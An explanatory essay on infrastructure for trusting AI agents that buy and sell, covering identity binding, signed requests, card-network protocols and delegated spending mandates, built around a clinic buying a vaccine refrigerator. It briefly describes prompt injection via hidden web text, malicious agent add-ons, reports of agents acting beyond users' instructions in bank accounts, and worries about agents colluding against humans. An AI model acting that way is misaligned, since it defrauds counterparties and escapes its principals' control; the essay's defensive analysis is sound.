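# Trust infrastructure for AI agents that negotiate, transact and act in the physical world

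## Agents that act for people, and what it means to trust them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or steering a machine, with little step-by-step direction from a person. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent on the other side of a deal. Trust infrastructure is the set of shared technical systems, protocols and institutions outside the agent that let parties rely on it even when the two sides have never met.

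*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from conventional programs, which need exact instructions. An agent can work from vague instructions and deal directly with other parties, such as a flight-booking site. The paper also distinguishes an agent from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, tools, memory and history. This distinction matters for trust because two instances of the same commercial model may serve an honest pharmacist and a fraudster. A counterparty therefore learns little from hearing that an agent runs on a well-known model.

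People have been quick to give AI agents real power. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users connect to their own email, files and accounts, gained millions of users, according to *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026). Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative, an organisation concerned with moving personal data safely between services. The paper also reports that researchers found that between 12 and 20 per cent of the add-on "skills" in online repositories for OpenClaw and similar agents were deliberately harmful.

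### A refrigerator for a clinic

Suppose a small clinic asks its agent to find a used vaccine refrigerator. The agent finds a reseller whose agent handles enquiries. The clinic would pay up to £2,000 for a refrigerator in good condition, and the reseller's cost is £1,200. The two agents agree on £1,600, and a delivery robot brings the refrigerator. Nobody at the clinic has spoken to the reseller or inspected the refrigerator, and a hidden fault could spoil £10,000 of vaccines.

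The sale creates £800 of value, the gap between £2,000 and £1,200, and at £1,600 each side takes half. Now set the possible loss beside the clinic's £400. Let *p* be the chance that the refrigerator has a fault that ruins the stock, and assume that a faulty machine is worthless and that nobody compensates the clinic. At a price *P* the clinic gains 2,000 − *P* if the machine is sound and loses *P* + 10,000 if it is not. Buying pays on average only if

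*p* < (2,000 − *P*) / 12,000.

At £1,600, the clinic should buy only if the chance of such a fault is below about 3.3 per cent. At £1,200, the lowest price the reseller could accept, the limit rises to 6.7 per cent. A clinic that puts the chance at one in ten should therefore refuse at any of these prices, and even an honest reseller with a good refrigerator loses the sale. Negotiating the price cannot solve this, so the clinic needs evidence about the refrigerator or protection against the loss.

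Both of those cost something. *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, a paper by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, calls this cost "trust overhead". It makes dealings slower, more expensive and less certain, and sometimes prevents them. In the refrigerator sale, the two sides have £800 between them to spend on trust overhead, and an engineer's visit and a solicitor's letter could easily use that up.

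The clinic already manages to buy from strangers when it orders from a web page or sends an employee to a trade counter. But an ordinary web page shows an offer without bargaining, and a person reads it and decides whether to pay. The reseller's agent writes each message in reply to the last. It can press on whatever the clinic's agent seems to prioritize, and it can send text that the clinic's agent mistakes for an instruction, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. An employee can adapt in the same way, but her employer knows her name, has seen her references and can dismiss or sue her if she steals the money. Chan and colleagues point out that agents are not legal entities, so these safeguards work only on a person or firm behind the agent, if someone can find one. The reseller knows just as little about the clinic's agent.

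### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, someone who trusts accepts some vulnerability and relies on the other party to be competent and willing to do a particular thing. A buyer can therefore trust a reseller to describe a refrigerator honestly without trusting him to look after a child. *Trust* also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which has a trustworthy target. Trust can be justified but not well-grounded, as when a clinic studies a dishonest seller's document and is fooled by an excellent forgery. If the clinic instead buys on a whim from a seller who happens to be honest, its trust is well-grounded only by luck.

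Philosophers dispute what trust adds to reliance. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance, such as our reliance on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. AI agents are hard to classify because they fall somewhere between an alarm clock and a human colleague. For a sale between strangers, it seems enough to define trust as willingness to rely on the other side, and trustworthiness as deserving that reliance. Critics object that this definition loses the difference between trusting and relying. That loss matters in an account of friendship, but it is tolerable when deciding whether to release a £1,600 payment.

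Assurance provides the evidence that connects trust to trustworthiness. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The term was first used this way in accountancy. People were willing to rely on OpenClaw far more than such evidence justified. The honest reseller has the opposite problem, because he deserves trust but cannot show it.

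Bad assurance can be worse than none. TRUSTe, a company later called TrustArc, gave websites a seal for their privacy practices. Chan and colleagues describe later research that found the company often made no checks, and that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Economists call this adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have the most to gain from a seal that is easy to get.

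The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that there would be no need for trust if the other party were guaranteed to come through. A fair amount of what people call trust infrastructure reduces what the clinic has to take on faith. With escrow, for example, a third party holds the £1,600 until the refrigerator has kept a steady temperature for a week. The clinic then risks less on the reseller's word, but it has to rely on the third party.

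### Changing the agent or changing its surroundings

Much research on safe agents changes the agent itself, by fine-tuning the model, filtering its training data or writing better prompts. Chan and colleagues call these changes system-level interventions and contrast them with agent infrastructure, which they define as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" designed to mediate and influence how agents interact with and affect their environments. The definition excludes the memory systems and cloud computers that an agent needs just to run.

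Their analogy is road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the road. In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, a 2024 podcast interview, Filan asked Chan why anyone should want measures of the second kind for AI. Chan thought that changing the AI itself was useful and probably necessary, but liable to fail, because competition may lead developers to skip it and researchers do not understand well how trained behaviour carries over to new situations. Filan then distinguished three kinds of road measure: bright lane markings help drivers who want to drive well, speed bumps slow everybody, and number plates let the authorities trace bad drivers afterwards. Chan replied that identification works even when agents are bad, because other agents can refuse to deal with them, whereas clearer information helps only agents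 disposed to act on it. Any piece of infrastructure can be tested the same way, by asking whether it still works when the agent on the other side is hostile.

Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by three functions: attribution, interaction and response. Attribution ties actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties. It includes identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person, and certification, which backs claims about how an agent behaves or what tools it can use. It also includes agent IDs, which identify single instances of an agent, as tail numbers identify aircraft. In the refrigerator sale, the clinic could use attribution to find out whose agent had sent the offer.

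Interaction infrastructure shapes dealings as they happen. An agent channel separates agents' traffic from other traffic, so a service under attack can block agents and keep serving people. An oversight layer flags questionable actions and lets a person or a trusted program step in, for instance when the clinic's agent is about to pay. Communication protocols let agents from different developers exchange messages, and commitment devices such as escrow hold both sides to their agreement.

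Response infrastructure deals with harm through incident reporting systems and rollbacks, which void or undo an action. A bank can reverse a payment of £1,600, but a rollback can't restore goods that spoiled overnight in a faulty refrigerator. Chan and colleagues accept that physical harm calls for prevention or compensation instead.

They acknowledge that agent infrastructure has limits. It is "a platform for policies and norms", and a tool that links an agent to its user does not settle who should pay for a loss. Some tools are useful immediately, since the clinic could put an oversight layer on its own agent without anyone else's cooperation. But an agent ID is useless until counterparties recognise it. Poor standards are also hard to replace. The internet's networks share routes for traffic through the Border Gateway Protocol, which lets any network claim to have a route to any other.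 In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that checks such claims.

Chan and colleagues' definition leaves out laws and regulators. Trust infrastructure is a broader term that also covers institutions such as courts, insurers and certifying bodies. People differ over what to emphasise. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a set of answers for applicants to its funding programme, uses "trust" largely in the sense of cryptography and cyber-security. Riley wants "boring, ordinary, transparent, effective institutions" to vet software so that ordinary users don't have to think about it. The clinic can use cryptography to show that the reseller signed the contract, but it needs an institution to make him honour it.

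### Can coordination come first?

ARIA is funding a public programme based on the idea of working outside the agent, with a budget of £49.8 million (*Scaling Trust Call for proposals*, 2026). The programme aims to build tools that let agents deal securely with one another in untrusted environments while respecting their users' preferences, and to test those tools in open competitions in an "Arena". ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2025), the programme's thesis, explains the reasoning.

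ARIA names three conditions for agents to deal with one another usefully on people's behalf. Alignment means agents follow their principals' preferences closely enough to represent them faithfully. Intelligence means they are capable enough for the task. Coordination means they can negotiate, verify and enlist others despite competing objectives, unequal information and hostile surroundings. ARIA believes industry is already working on alignment and intelligence. It proposes to treat coordination as a separate problem and make progress on it "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

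This approach has a good deal of merit, because escrow holds the clinic's money regardless of the goals or competence of the reseller's agent. Such tools are needed even when everyone is honest. ARIA uses "adversarial" to mean that parties have opposing interests, and an honest reseller who wants £1,900 for his refrigerator has interests opposed to the clinic's.

The separation looks weaker on the clinic's own side of the deal. ARIA divides the tools it wants into four components. The first turns a user's loose wishes into a security policy, meaning the rules an agent must keep during a task, such as what it may reveal or spend. The second negotiates a policy both sides can accept, the third picks or designs a protocol to carry it out, and the fourth reports back to the user in a form the user can check. Turning loose wishes into rules is close to alignment, and here ARIA itself asks how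 to avoid losing control of an agent through badly specified goals. If the clinic's agent misunderstands its task and orders a drinks cooler, the wrong purchase will go through even with sound escrow and valid signatures. Designing protocols also takes intelligence. The upper end of ARIA's scale for that component is an agent that discovers new cryptographic methods unaided, and ARIA worries that agents with a command of cryptography might collude against humans. The separation seems right about where research can begin, but doubtful as a description of what a finished system could do without.

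ARIA also describes its aim in terms of contracts, using the word broadly enough to include a security protocol between two programs. Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the deal, and ARIA believes that AI is collapsing them. No one today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution, but a delivery van's agent might pay residents' agents a small fee to enter their street. The refrigerator sale suggests that the collapse will be uneven, because agents make it nearly free to search and haggle but not to find out whether the compressor works.

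ARIA says the dangers of failing to build secure tools range from catastrophic failures to stifling what the technology could do. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), a notice to firms that might build the Arena, warns that agents will either stay "powerful but isolated" or act in the real world with no security. Both accounts are assertions, and the risk of harm needs a separate argument from the risk of lost benefits.

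### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most technical proposals in this field reuse a few tools of ordinary internet security. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same string, changing one character gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. If the reseller's agent sends the hash of the refrigerator's service record on Monday and the record itself on Friday, the clinic's agent can hash the record and check whether it has changed since Monday. But a hash alone does not hide data that can be guessed. If the clinic sent the hash of its top price in whole pounds, the reseller's agent could hash every number up to 10,000 and find the match almost instantly.

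A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a message, the signer's software typically computes the message's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. If someone changes £1,600 to £1,500 after signing, the check fails. A successful check shows that someone with access to the private key signed the message, but not who they are or whether the message is true. If an attacker tricks the reseller's agent into signing an offer, the signature will still pass the check.

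A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given name. When a browser connects to a shop's website, the site sends a certificate for its domain name. The browser checks the issuer's signature, usually through a chain of certificates that ends in an issuer it already accepts, and confirms that the certificate is still in date. The site then proves that it holds the matching private key. These checks show only that the site controls its domain name, so a fraudulent shop can hold a valid certificate for its own domain. Signed statements about an agent or its principal, such as a statement that an agent acts for a certain registered company, are called credentials and work in a similar way.

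Security then depends entirely on the issuer. Unmitigated Risk's *Another Sleeping Giant* (2025) describes how an obscure issuer, Fina RDC 2020, produced certificates it should never have issued for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for encrypted look-ups of domain names. An attacker who had such a certificate and announced a false route, like the one that brought down YouTube, could have intercepted people's traffic.

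Encryption and signatures made possible a digital economy that ARIA puts at £24 trillion, but they do not verify facts about physical things. If the reseller signs a temperature log, the signature shows whose key signed it, but not whether the sensor was in the right refrigerator.

### What the clinic needs to know

Before the clinic parts with £1,600 and loads the machine with vaccines, it needs answers to seven questions.

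1. Identity: which agent is making this offer, and which person or firm answers for it?
2. Authority: has the reseller permitted its agent to sell this refrigerator on these terms, and what has the clinic permitted its own agent to spend?
3. Negotiation: how can the clinic's agent get a fair price without giving away the £2,000 limit or being talked out of its instructions?
4. Commitment: what will make the reseller deliver once the clinic has paid, or the clinic pay once the reseller has delivered?
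5. Proof: what can the reseller's side demonstrate about its software and records, and about the refrigerator itself, to someone who takes nothing on its word?
6. Reputation: what do earlier sales by this reseller and this agent reveal about the present one?
7. Recourse: if the refrigerator fails and the vaccines spoil, who makes good the £10,000?

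## Which agent this is and who answers for it

Browsers and bots have long identified themselves to websites with a line of text, the User-Agent string, but an agent can put any name there, including one copied from another program. The internet address behind a request often leads only to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. A reseller that receives an online order for a refrigerator therefore can't tell a clinic's agent from a program posing as one.

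Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent, an instance or an action. A bank authenticates a legal identity when it checks a new customer's passport. A binding can name several parties. If a nurse starts a clinic's agent and a manager reviews its purchases, the nurse, the manager and the clinic may all bear some responsibility for what the agent buys. Certification can back claims about an agent's tools, what data it collects or how much it may do unsupervised, and the issuer can revoke a claim. An agent ID can carry an instance's certificates.

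### Model, product and instance

Suppose the clinic's agent is a software firm's shopping assistant that runs on an AI laboratory's model. The model, the assistant and the clinic's running copy of the assistant need separate identifiers because different facts apply to each. If researchers find that the model is vulnerable to a certain trick, the warning applies to every assistant built on it. A certificate showing that the assistant asks for approval before spending more than £500 is relevant to everyone who uses that assistant. The £2,000 limit, the clinic's name and anything a dishonest seller has inserted into the agent's memory apply only to the clinic's copy.

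Mixing up these levels can lead a shop to block customers who did nothing wrong. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, uses the example key name "visa/chatgpt-prod" in its experimental guide for merchants, *Accept agent traffic without getting scraped*. That name stands for a product, so if one user's agent floods a shop with fake orders, blocking the key also turns away every other user of the product.

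### Checking a signed request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, a September draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen) describes how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on the protocol.

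Visa's protocol is already in use. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were buying from independent European merchants, including lastminute.com, with cards from more than 30 issuers. By October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

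When the clinic's agent visits the reseller's shop, the check goes like this:

1. The agent signs its request. It adds the web address where its provider publishes public keys, the name of the key it is using, the times between which the signature is valid, and a list of the parts of the request that the signature covers.
2. The shop finds the key. Its software downloads the directory of keys from that address, picks the key that the request names, and keeps a copy for later. Under Visa's protocol it looks in a directory that Visa runs, which lists only agents registered with Visa.
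3. The shop verifies the signature. It rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and tests the signature with the public key.
4. The shop checks freshness. The current time must fall within the signature's period of validity. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare's guide to Visa's protocol gives eight minutes. Visa also requires a nonce, a string that the agent uses only once. The shop remembers each nonce until the signature expires and rejects any request that repeats one.
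5. The shop reads what came with the request. In Visa's protocol a tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. With the customer's consent, the request can also carry an email address, a phone number or a loyalty number, as Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) explains. A purchase includes a payment token that Visa issued for that merchant and amount.

Web Bot Auth stops after the fourth step. According to Meunier and Major, a pass shows only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The key belongs to the agent's provider, so the reseller learns which firm's assistant is calling but nothing about the clinic. Visa's protocol tries to fill that gap with the customer details.

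A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. If it covers only the shop's domain name, anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature on any page of the site until it expires. Such a signature also leaves out the message body, which usually contains the order details. A compromised relay between the agent and the shop could change one refrigerator to ten, and the signature would still pass. The agent can prevent this by signing a hash of the body, but Web Bot Auth makes that optional. Visa's protocol ties each signature to a particular page and signs the payment details separately.

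If the shop can't complete the check, perhaps because the key directory is offline, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified rather than invalid. If a request has no signature at all, the shop can't tell whether it came from a person, a harmless program or a thief.

### Knowing the agent means knowing the firm

Banks must establish who their customers are under "know your customer" rules, and the payments industry now talks of "know your agent". PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) summarises a version from Johnny Ayers, head of the identity company Socure. It involves establishing who and what the agent is, confirming what it may do, holding it accountable for each action, and monitoring its behaviour against approved limits. Visa does some of this by vetting agents before each receives a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol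 to secure the AI shopping boom*.

Accountability has to end with a person or a firm. David Birch, a writer on digital identity and payments, argues that people can't know an agent without knowing the business behind it. *Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (Birch, 2026) says an agent's credential is only as good as the chain of authority behind it. *What–or whom–do you trust?*, from Riley's Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), recommends finding the agent, then the legal entity behind it, then that entity's policies and practices. DTI already runs a registry for services that move personal data. Depending on the level of trust a service applies for, DTI verifies the provider's identity, examines its privacy policy and security credentials, and reviews what it tells users, but these checks don't involve testing a model.

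Birch adds that buyers' agents need to check sellers as well. In the refrigerator sale, checking the seller matters more, because the reseller risks little once he has been paid, while the clinic could lose £11,600, counting the price and the vaccines. Visa's protocol identifies the clinic's agent to the reseller, but the clinic gets only an ordinary website certificate, which shows that the reseller controls his domain name. If he takes cards, his bank has probably checked him, but the clinic's agent can't see those checks.

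### Who vouches for the key

A signature is useful only if the shop has reason to connect the key with a party it cares about. DTI lists several competing ways to make that connection, and the card networks add their own directories.

| Design | Examples in 2026 | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published keys | Web Bot Auth, AAuth | Whoever controls a web address published this key there |
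| Domain-based registry | Aria.bar | The registry links this agent to an internet domain |
| Card-network directory | Visa, Mastercard | The network has registered this agent |
| Blockchain registry | ERC-8004, AgentDID | Whoever holds this key made this entry |
| State-issued identity | Estonia | A government issued this identity |

Self-publishing is the easiest to set up, since a provider needs only a website. AAuth extends it by letting a provider publish a separate key for every instance. Self-publishing works well for recognising returning visitors, which was Meunier and Major's aim, but a newcomer can offer only its own claims about itself. Whoever controls the web address also controls the identity. If a reseller lets its domain lapse, the next owner can publish new keys there, and shops that recognised the reseller's agent will mistake the new owner's agent for it.

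Aria.bar, a nonprofit unrelated to the UK funding agency ARIA, anchors its registry in the domain name system. This gives shops a common place to look up agents, but domain names are cheap and their public records often hide the owner. A card network's directory offers more assurance because someone has vetted the agents in it. Birch objects that registration with a network is not portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is.

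A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single operator can quietly alter an entry. This protects entries from tampering but doesn't ensure that they are true. ERC-8004 and AgentDID rely on self-certification, as DTI notes, so an impostor's false entry gets the same protection as an honest one.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, makes a better case for decentralised identifiers, which their holders control without depending on any one platform. An agent booking a trip may deal with an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm that have no arrangement with one another. Having each firm recognise every other firm's log-ins would not scale, and neither would sending everyone through one universal provider. A portable identifier avoids both. But the hotel still needs an issuer it trusts to sign the credentials it accepts.

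State-issued identity is the most direct way to trace an agent to someone a court can reach. Estonia already lets agents obtain official digital identities. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, financial institutions in Europe must accept the EU's digital identity wallet for authenticating payments by November 2027. But the wallet is designed for a person to approve each transaction, perhaps with a face scan. It can't yet represent a limited permission, such as allowing an agent to spend €50 on groceries this week. The wallet can identify the principal, but a separate mechanism has to link the principal to the agent.

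For the refrigerator, combining two methods would probably work best. The reseller could publish his agent's key at his own domain, and a bank or company register could issue a credential that ties that domain to a named company.

### Hard cases

Suppose an auditor certifies on Monday that the reseller's agent is honest about defects. On Tuesday the reseller moves it to a cheaper model and tells it not to mention compressor faults. The agent signs with the same key, so every check still passes. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that validating a signature ensures that "the request, and thus the agent" is authentic and unaltered. That is true of the request but not of the agent, because the signature covers neither the model nor its instructions.

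A better certificate would expire quickly and contain a hash of the model and its instructions. The clinic would still need evidence of which program is actually running, which usually requires special hardware. Even that evidence would not show a change in the agent's behavior caused by a message it read an hour ago.

A copied key is worse in one respect, because the thief's requests look exactly like the real agent's. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The provider can only delete it from the directory, and each shop may keep accepting it until the shop's saved copy expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's example. They say short signature lifetimes are the only faster remedy. But those mainly stop someone who has copied a signed request, since a thief with the key can sign new ones.

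In Visa's protocol, the same private key signs the request, the customer details and the payment details, according to *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party summary by Legal Context Protocol. Someone who stole this key could therefore also sign false customer details, but would still need a payment token from Visa. The theft would expose every user of a product if all its agents shared the key, but only one user if each instance had its own.

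Suppose the reseller's credential is genuine and names a real company, formed last week with £1 of capital and a director who rents out his name. Birch calls this "a well-signed statement about nobody". The clinic could sue over its spoiled vaccines, win, and collect nothing. A useful check on the business would establish who owns it, how long it has traded, and whether it has the assets or insurance to meet a £10,000 claim.

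A dealer might run ten thousand agents against a shop that sells two concert tickets to each customer. If the shop counts instances, the dealer can get 20,000 tickets. If it counts product keys, all the users of a popular assistant get two tickets between them. The shop needs to count principals, so each instance has to carry its own identifier and one shared by every agent working for the same principal. Web Bot Auth can't enforce this because, as Meunier and Major accept, nothing stops an agent from abandoning one web address and setting up another. This also helps people who post fake reviews.

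### The cost to privacy

A shop has to recognise principals to count them, and if it can recognise them, it can also track them. Someone who looks at a few prices in a shop and leaves has revealed almost nothing about herself. If she instead sends an agent that uses Visa's protocol, and she has agreed to share her details, the shop may receive her email address and a reference number for her card. Cloudflare's guide describes these details to merchants as "the cleanest customer identifiers you'll ever get from a bot".

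Mastercard has merchants test whether personalised pricing applies to agents' purchases. Personalised prices can be discounts, but a reseller who can look up the clinic's past orders may work out that the clinic would pay £2,000.

Meunier and Major point out that a key that represents a company or a role exposes less than one tied to a particular person, and they advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary. This advice conflicts somewhat with their aim of letting a website recognise the same party again, because a shop that can recognise a returning customer can also build a file on her.

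Chan and colleagues answer that linking an agent to a legal identity doesn't require publishing that identity. A trusted intermediary could hold the clinic's name and release it only to authorised parties, for instance if the reseller took legal action. Or the agent could prove one limited fact, such as that a real person is responsible for it. Birch thinks merchants mostly need a few facts, such as that the buyer is over 18 and holds the card, and that European data protection law should stop them from collecting anything else.

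These measures have drawbacks. An intermediary keeps a list connecting agents to people, and criminals will want to steal that list and governments will want to search it. Someone also has to decide which requests for names to grant, and a clinic in one country might wait months for an answer from an intermediary in another.

An agent could avoid the list by proving only that a real person stands behind it, but nobody could find that person when the vaccines spoil. People could also rent out their proofs, as the company director rented out his name. An agent could instead use a different pseudonym at each shop, which would stop shops from pooling their records on a customer but also from warning one another about a fraudster.

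How much identification is reasonable seems to depend on what the other side could lose. A seller doesn't much need to know the name of someone who pays in full for a £5 cable, because that buyer can do little harm. A firm that sells medical equipment to strangers has a much weaker claim to anonymity, since it could seriously harm them.

### What a name leaves open

Suppose the clinic has a current key, a named company and good evidence that the company could pay a claim. The company's agent may still misread a listing and describe a drinks cooler as a vaccine refrigerator. Text hidden in a supplier's web page may manipulate the agent into sending the clinic the wrong bank details under a valid signature. Or the company may be dishonest and sell faulty machines under its own name. The reseller may likewise identify the clinic correctly without knowing whether it told its agent to spend £1,600.

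## What the agent has been permitted to do

The quickest way for the clinic to let its agent spend £1,600 is to give it the password to the clinic's bank account. This is impersonation, because the bank can't tell the agent's login from the clinic's. Under delegation, the clinic instead gives the agent limited authority of its own, and the agent openly says it is acting for the clinic. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) notes that finance has long depended on delegation. Asset managers trade for clients and brokers route their orders without pretending to be them.

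A password gives anyone who uses it all of the account owner's powers. An agent that logs in with a clinic's bank password to pay one invoice may also be able to add a payee, change the contact address or empty the account, and the bank will record these actions as the clinic's. The clinic also can't withdraw the agent's access without changing the password for everyone else who uses it.

### Agents inside American bank accounts

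Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for the news site Axios, that major American banks were finding unvetted AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases, the agent was impersonating the customer with their consent, using a username and password the customer had given it to log in. This breaks the rules of most banks, which require customers to log in themselves.

Mills also reported that some banks had tracked agents contacting call centres or appearing to act independently of their users' instructions. The evidence for this is much thinner, as it comes from unnamed people and includes no count of cases or losses. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, and EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) notes that Reuters had not confirmed the account. One bank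 executive told Mills that banks struggle to tell whether a user authorised an agent or the agent went rogue. This is hard to tell because the bank never saw the user's instructions to the agent.

*Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that several large banks settled within a week on the same policy of letting outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. In *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), a JPMorgan spokesperson says the bank blocks agents that use customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, firms that fetch account data with permission. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi has a similar policy and that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

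Banks have financial as well as security reasons for caution. Albu adds that lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. Customers would benefit at the banks' expense, so a ban on agents moving money also protects the banks' income.

Other firms allow more. Since August the German bank Scalable Capital has let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hong reports that the customer must approve each trade and that the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. The American broker Robinhood offers accounts for agents with separate funds, spending limits and a kill switch, though the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. In both cases the firm knows it is dealing with an agent and can treat the agent differently from the customer.

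### A mandate for one refrigerator

To delegate, the clinic needs a mandate, which is a signed record of what it has authorised its agent to do and within what limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposed building such records on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let an app read someone's calendar without learning their password. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do. By checking all three, a service can confirm that it is dealing with an agent and whose agent it is.

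The clinic's mandate for the refrigerator might contain these fields:

| Field | The clinic's entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The clinic, by its registration number | Doubt about who is buying |
| Agent | The public key of the clinic's own instance | Use by another copy of the same product |
| Action | Buy one used vaccine refrigerator | A second machine, a subscription or a loan |
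| Limit | £2,000 in total, including delivery | Overspending |
| Counterparty | The named reseller and his verified bank account | Payment to a stranger |
| Expiry | Friday at 17:00 | A purchase after the clinic has made other plans |
| Onward delegation | Delivery only, up to £100 | A hired agent buying goods |
| Serial number | Valid for one purchase | Using the same mandate twice |
| Signature | The manager's key | Changes to any other field |

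The manager's key must be one the agent can't use, perhaps because it stays on her phone. Otherwise anyone who took control of the agent could have it sign a new mandate for £20,000.

The counterparty field is hard to fill in before the agent has found a seller. The clinic could instead describe a type of seller, such as any firm with a credential from a certain trade body, but the mandate would then also cover every dishonest firm with that credential.

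Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) divides a mandate like this into two. In AP2, a checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate authorises the payment. Each can be open, which means that it sets constraints on a purchase still to come, or closed, which means that it covers one final purchase. The refrigerator sale would go roughly like this:

1. On Monday the manager signs open mandates for one vaccine refrigerator, costing at most £2,000, by Friday.
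2. The two agents agree on £1,600. The reseller's system signs a checkout that lists the machine, the price and the delivery address.
3. The clinic's agent compares the checkout with the open mandates and signs closed ones. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the closed mandate includes a hash of the checkout that the reseller signed, so neither side can later turn one refrigerator into two.
4. The reseller checks the checkout mandate, and his payment processor checks the payment mandate. They need to trace the agent's signature back to the manager's, because the agent's signature alone would show only that the agent approved its own purchase.
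5. The processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt to the clinic's agent.

If the manager is at her desk, she can skip the open mandates and approve the final checkout herself. AP2 calls this mode "human present".

The clinic doesn't want the reseller to see its £2,000 limit while they are negotiating, but whoever enforces the limit has to see it. Mandates in AP2 use a format called SD-JWT, which lets the holder of a signed document reveal some fields and withhold others. The agent could therefore hide the limit from the reseller and show it only to whoever checks the payment.

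Many descriptions of AP2 are out of date. Version 0.2 replaced the intent, cart and payment mandates of version 0.1 with the open and closed mandates described here, according to FARIGATE, which makes software for checking agents' payments. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, now also hosts AP2. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted reference implementation early in 2026. By August, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shops, specified how merchants could announce that they accept AP2 mandates. Real-time bank transfers are still only on AP2's roadmap, so it does little yet for customers whose banks have blocked their agents.

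Mastercard announced a similar system, Verifiable Intent, in March and published the specification for anyone to use. Legal Context Protocol describes it as a layered system developed jointly with Google. The card issuer signs a credential that ties the customer to her card and lasts about a year. The customer signs her constraints, such as a maximum amount. A final layer covers the agent's action, so that a verifier can compare it with what the customer allowed. In mid-2026 Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* still listed the specification as a draft, version 0.1.

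These records protect the clinic only if they reach the firms that can stop a payment. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely tell one another what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains the standards for chip cards, is developing a way for them to share this information.

### When one agent hires another

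The clinic's agent might hire a delivery company's agent, which might then hire a driver's agent. Gong argues that every economically significant step in such a chain has to stay within the principal's mandate, so checking whether the first agent had permission is no longer enough.

An agent can pass on only authority that it has. If *A*₀ is the set of actions that the clinic permits its own agent, *A*₁ the set that this agent permits the delivery company's agent, and so on, then

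*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ …

Each agent can pass on no more authority than it was given. The clinic's agent may buy a refrigerator and arrange delivery for at most £2,000 by Friday. It might permit the delivery company's agent to arrange this one delivery for at most £100 by Thursday, and that agent might permit the driver's agent only to open the clinic's loading bay between two and three o'clock. Each mandate names the recipient's key and carries the grantor's signature. The lock on the loading bay can therefore trace the mandates back to the clinic and stay shut if any is missing or permits more than the one before it.

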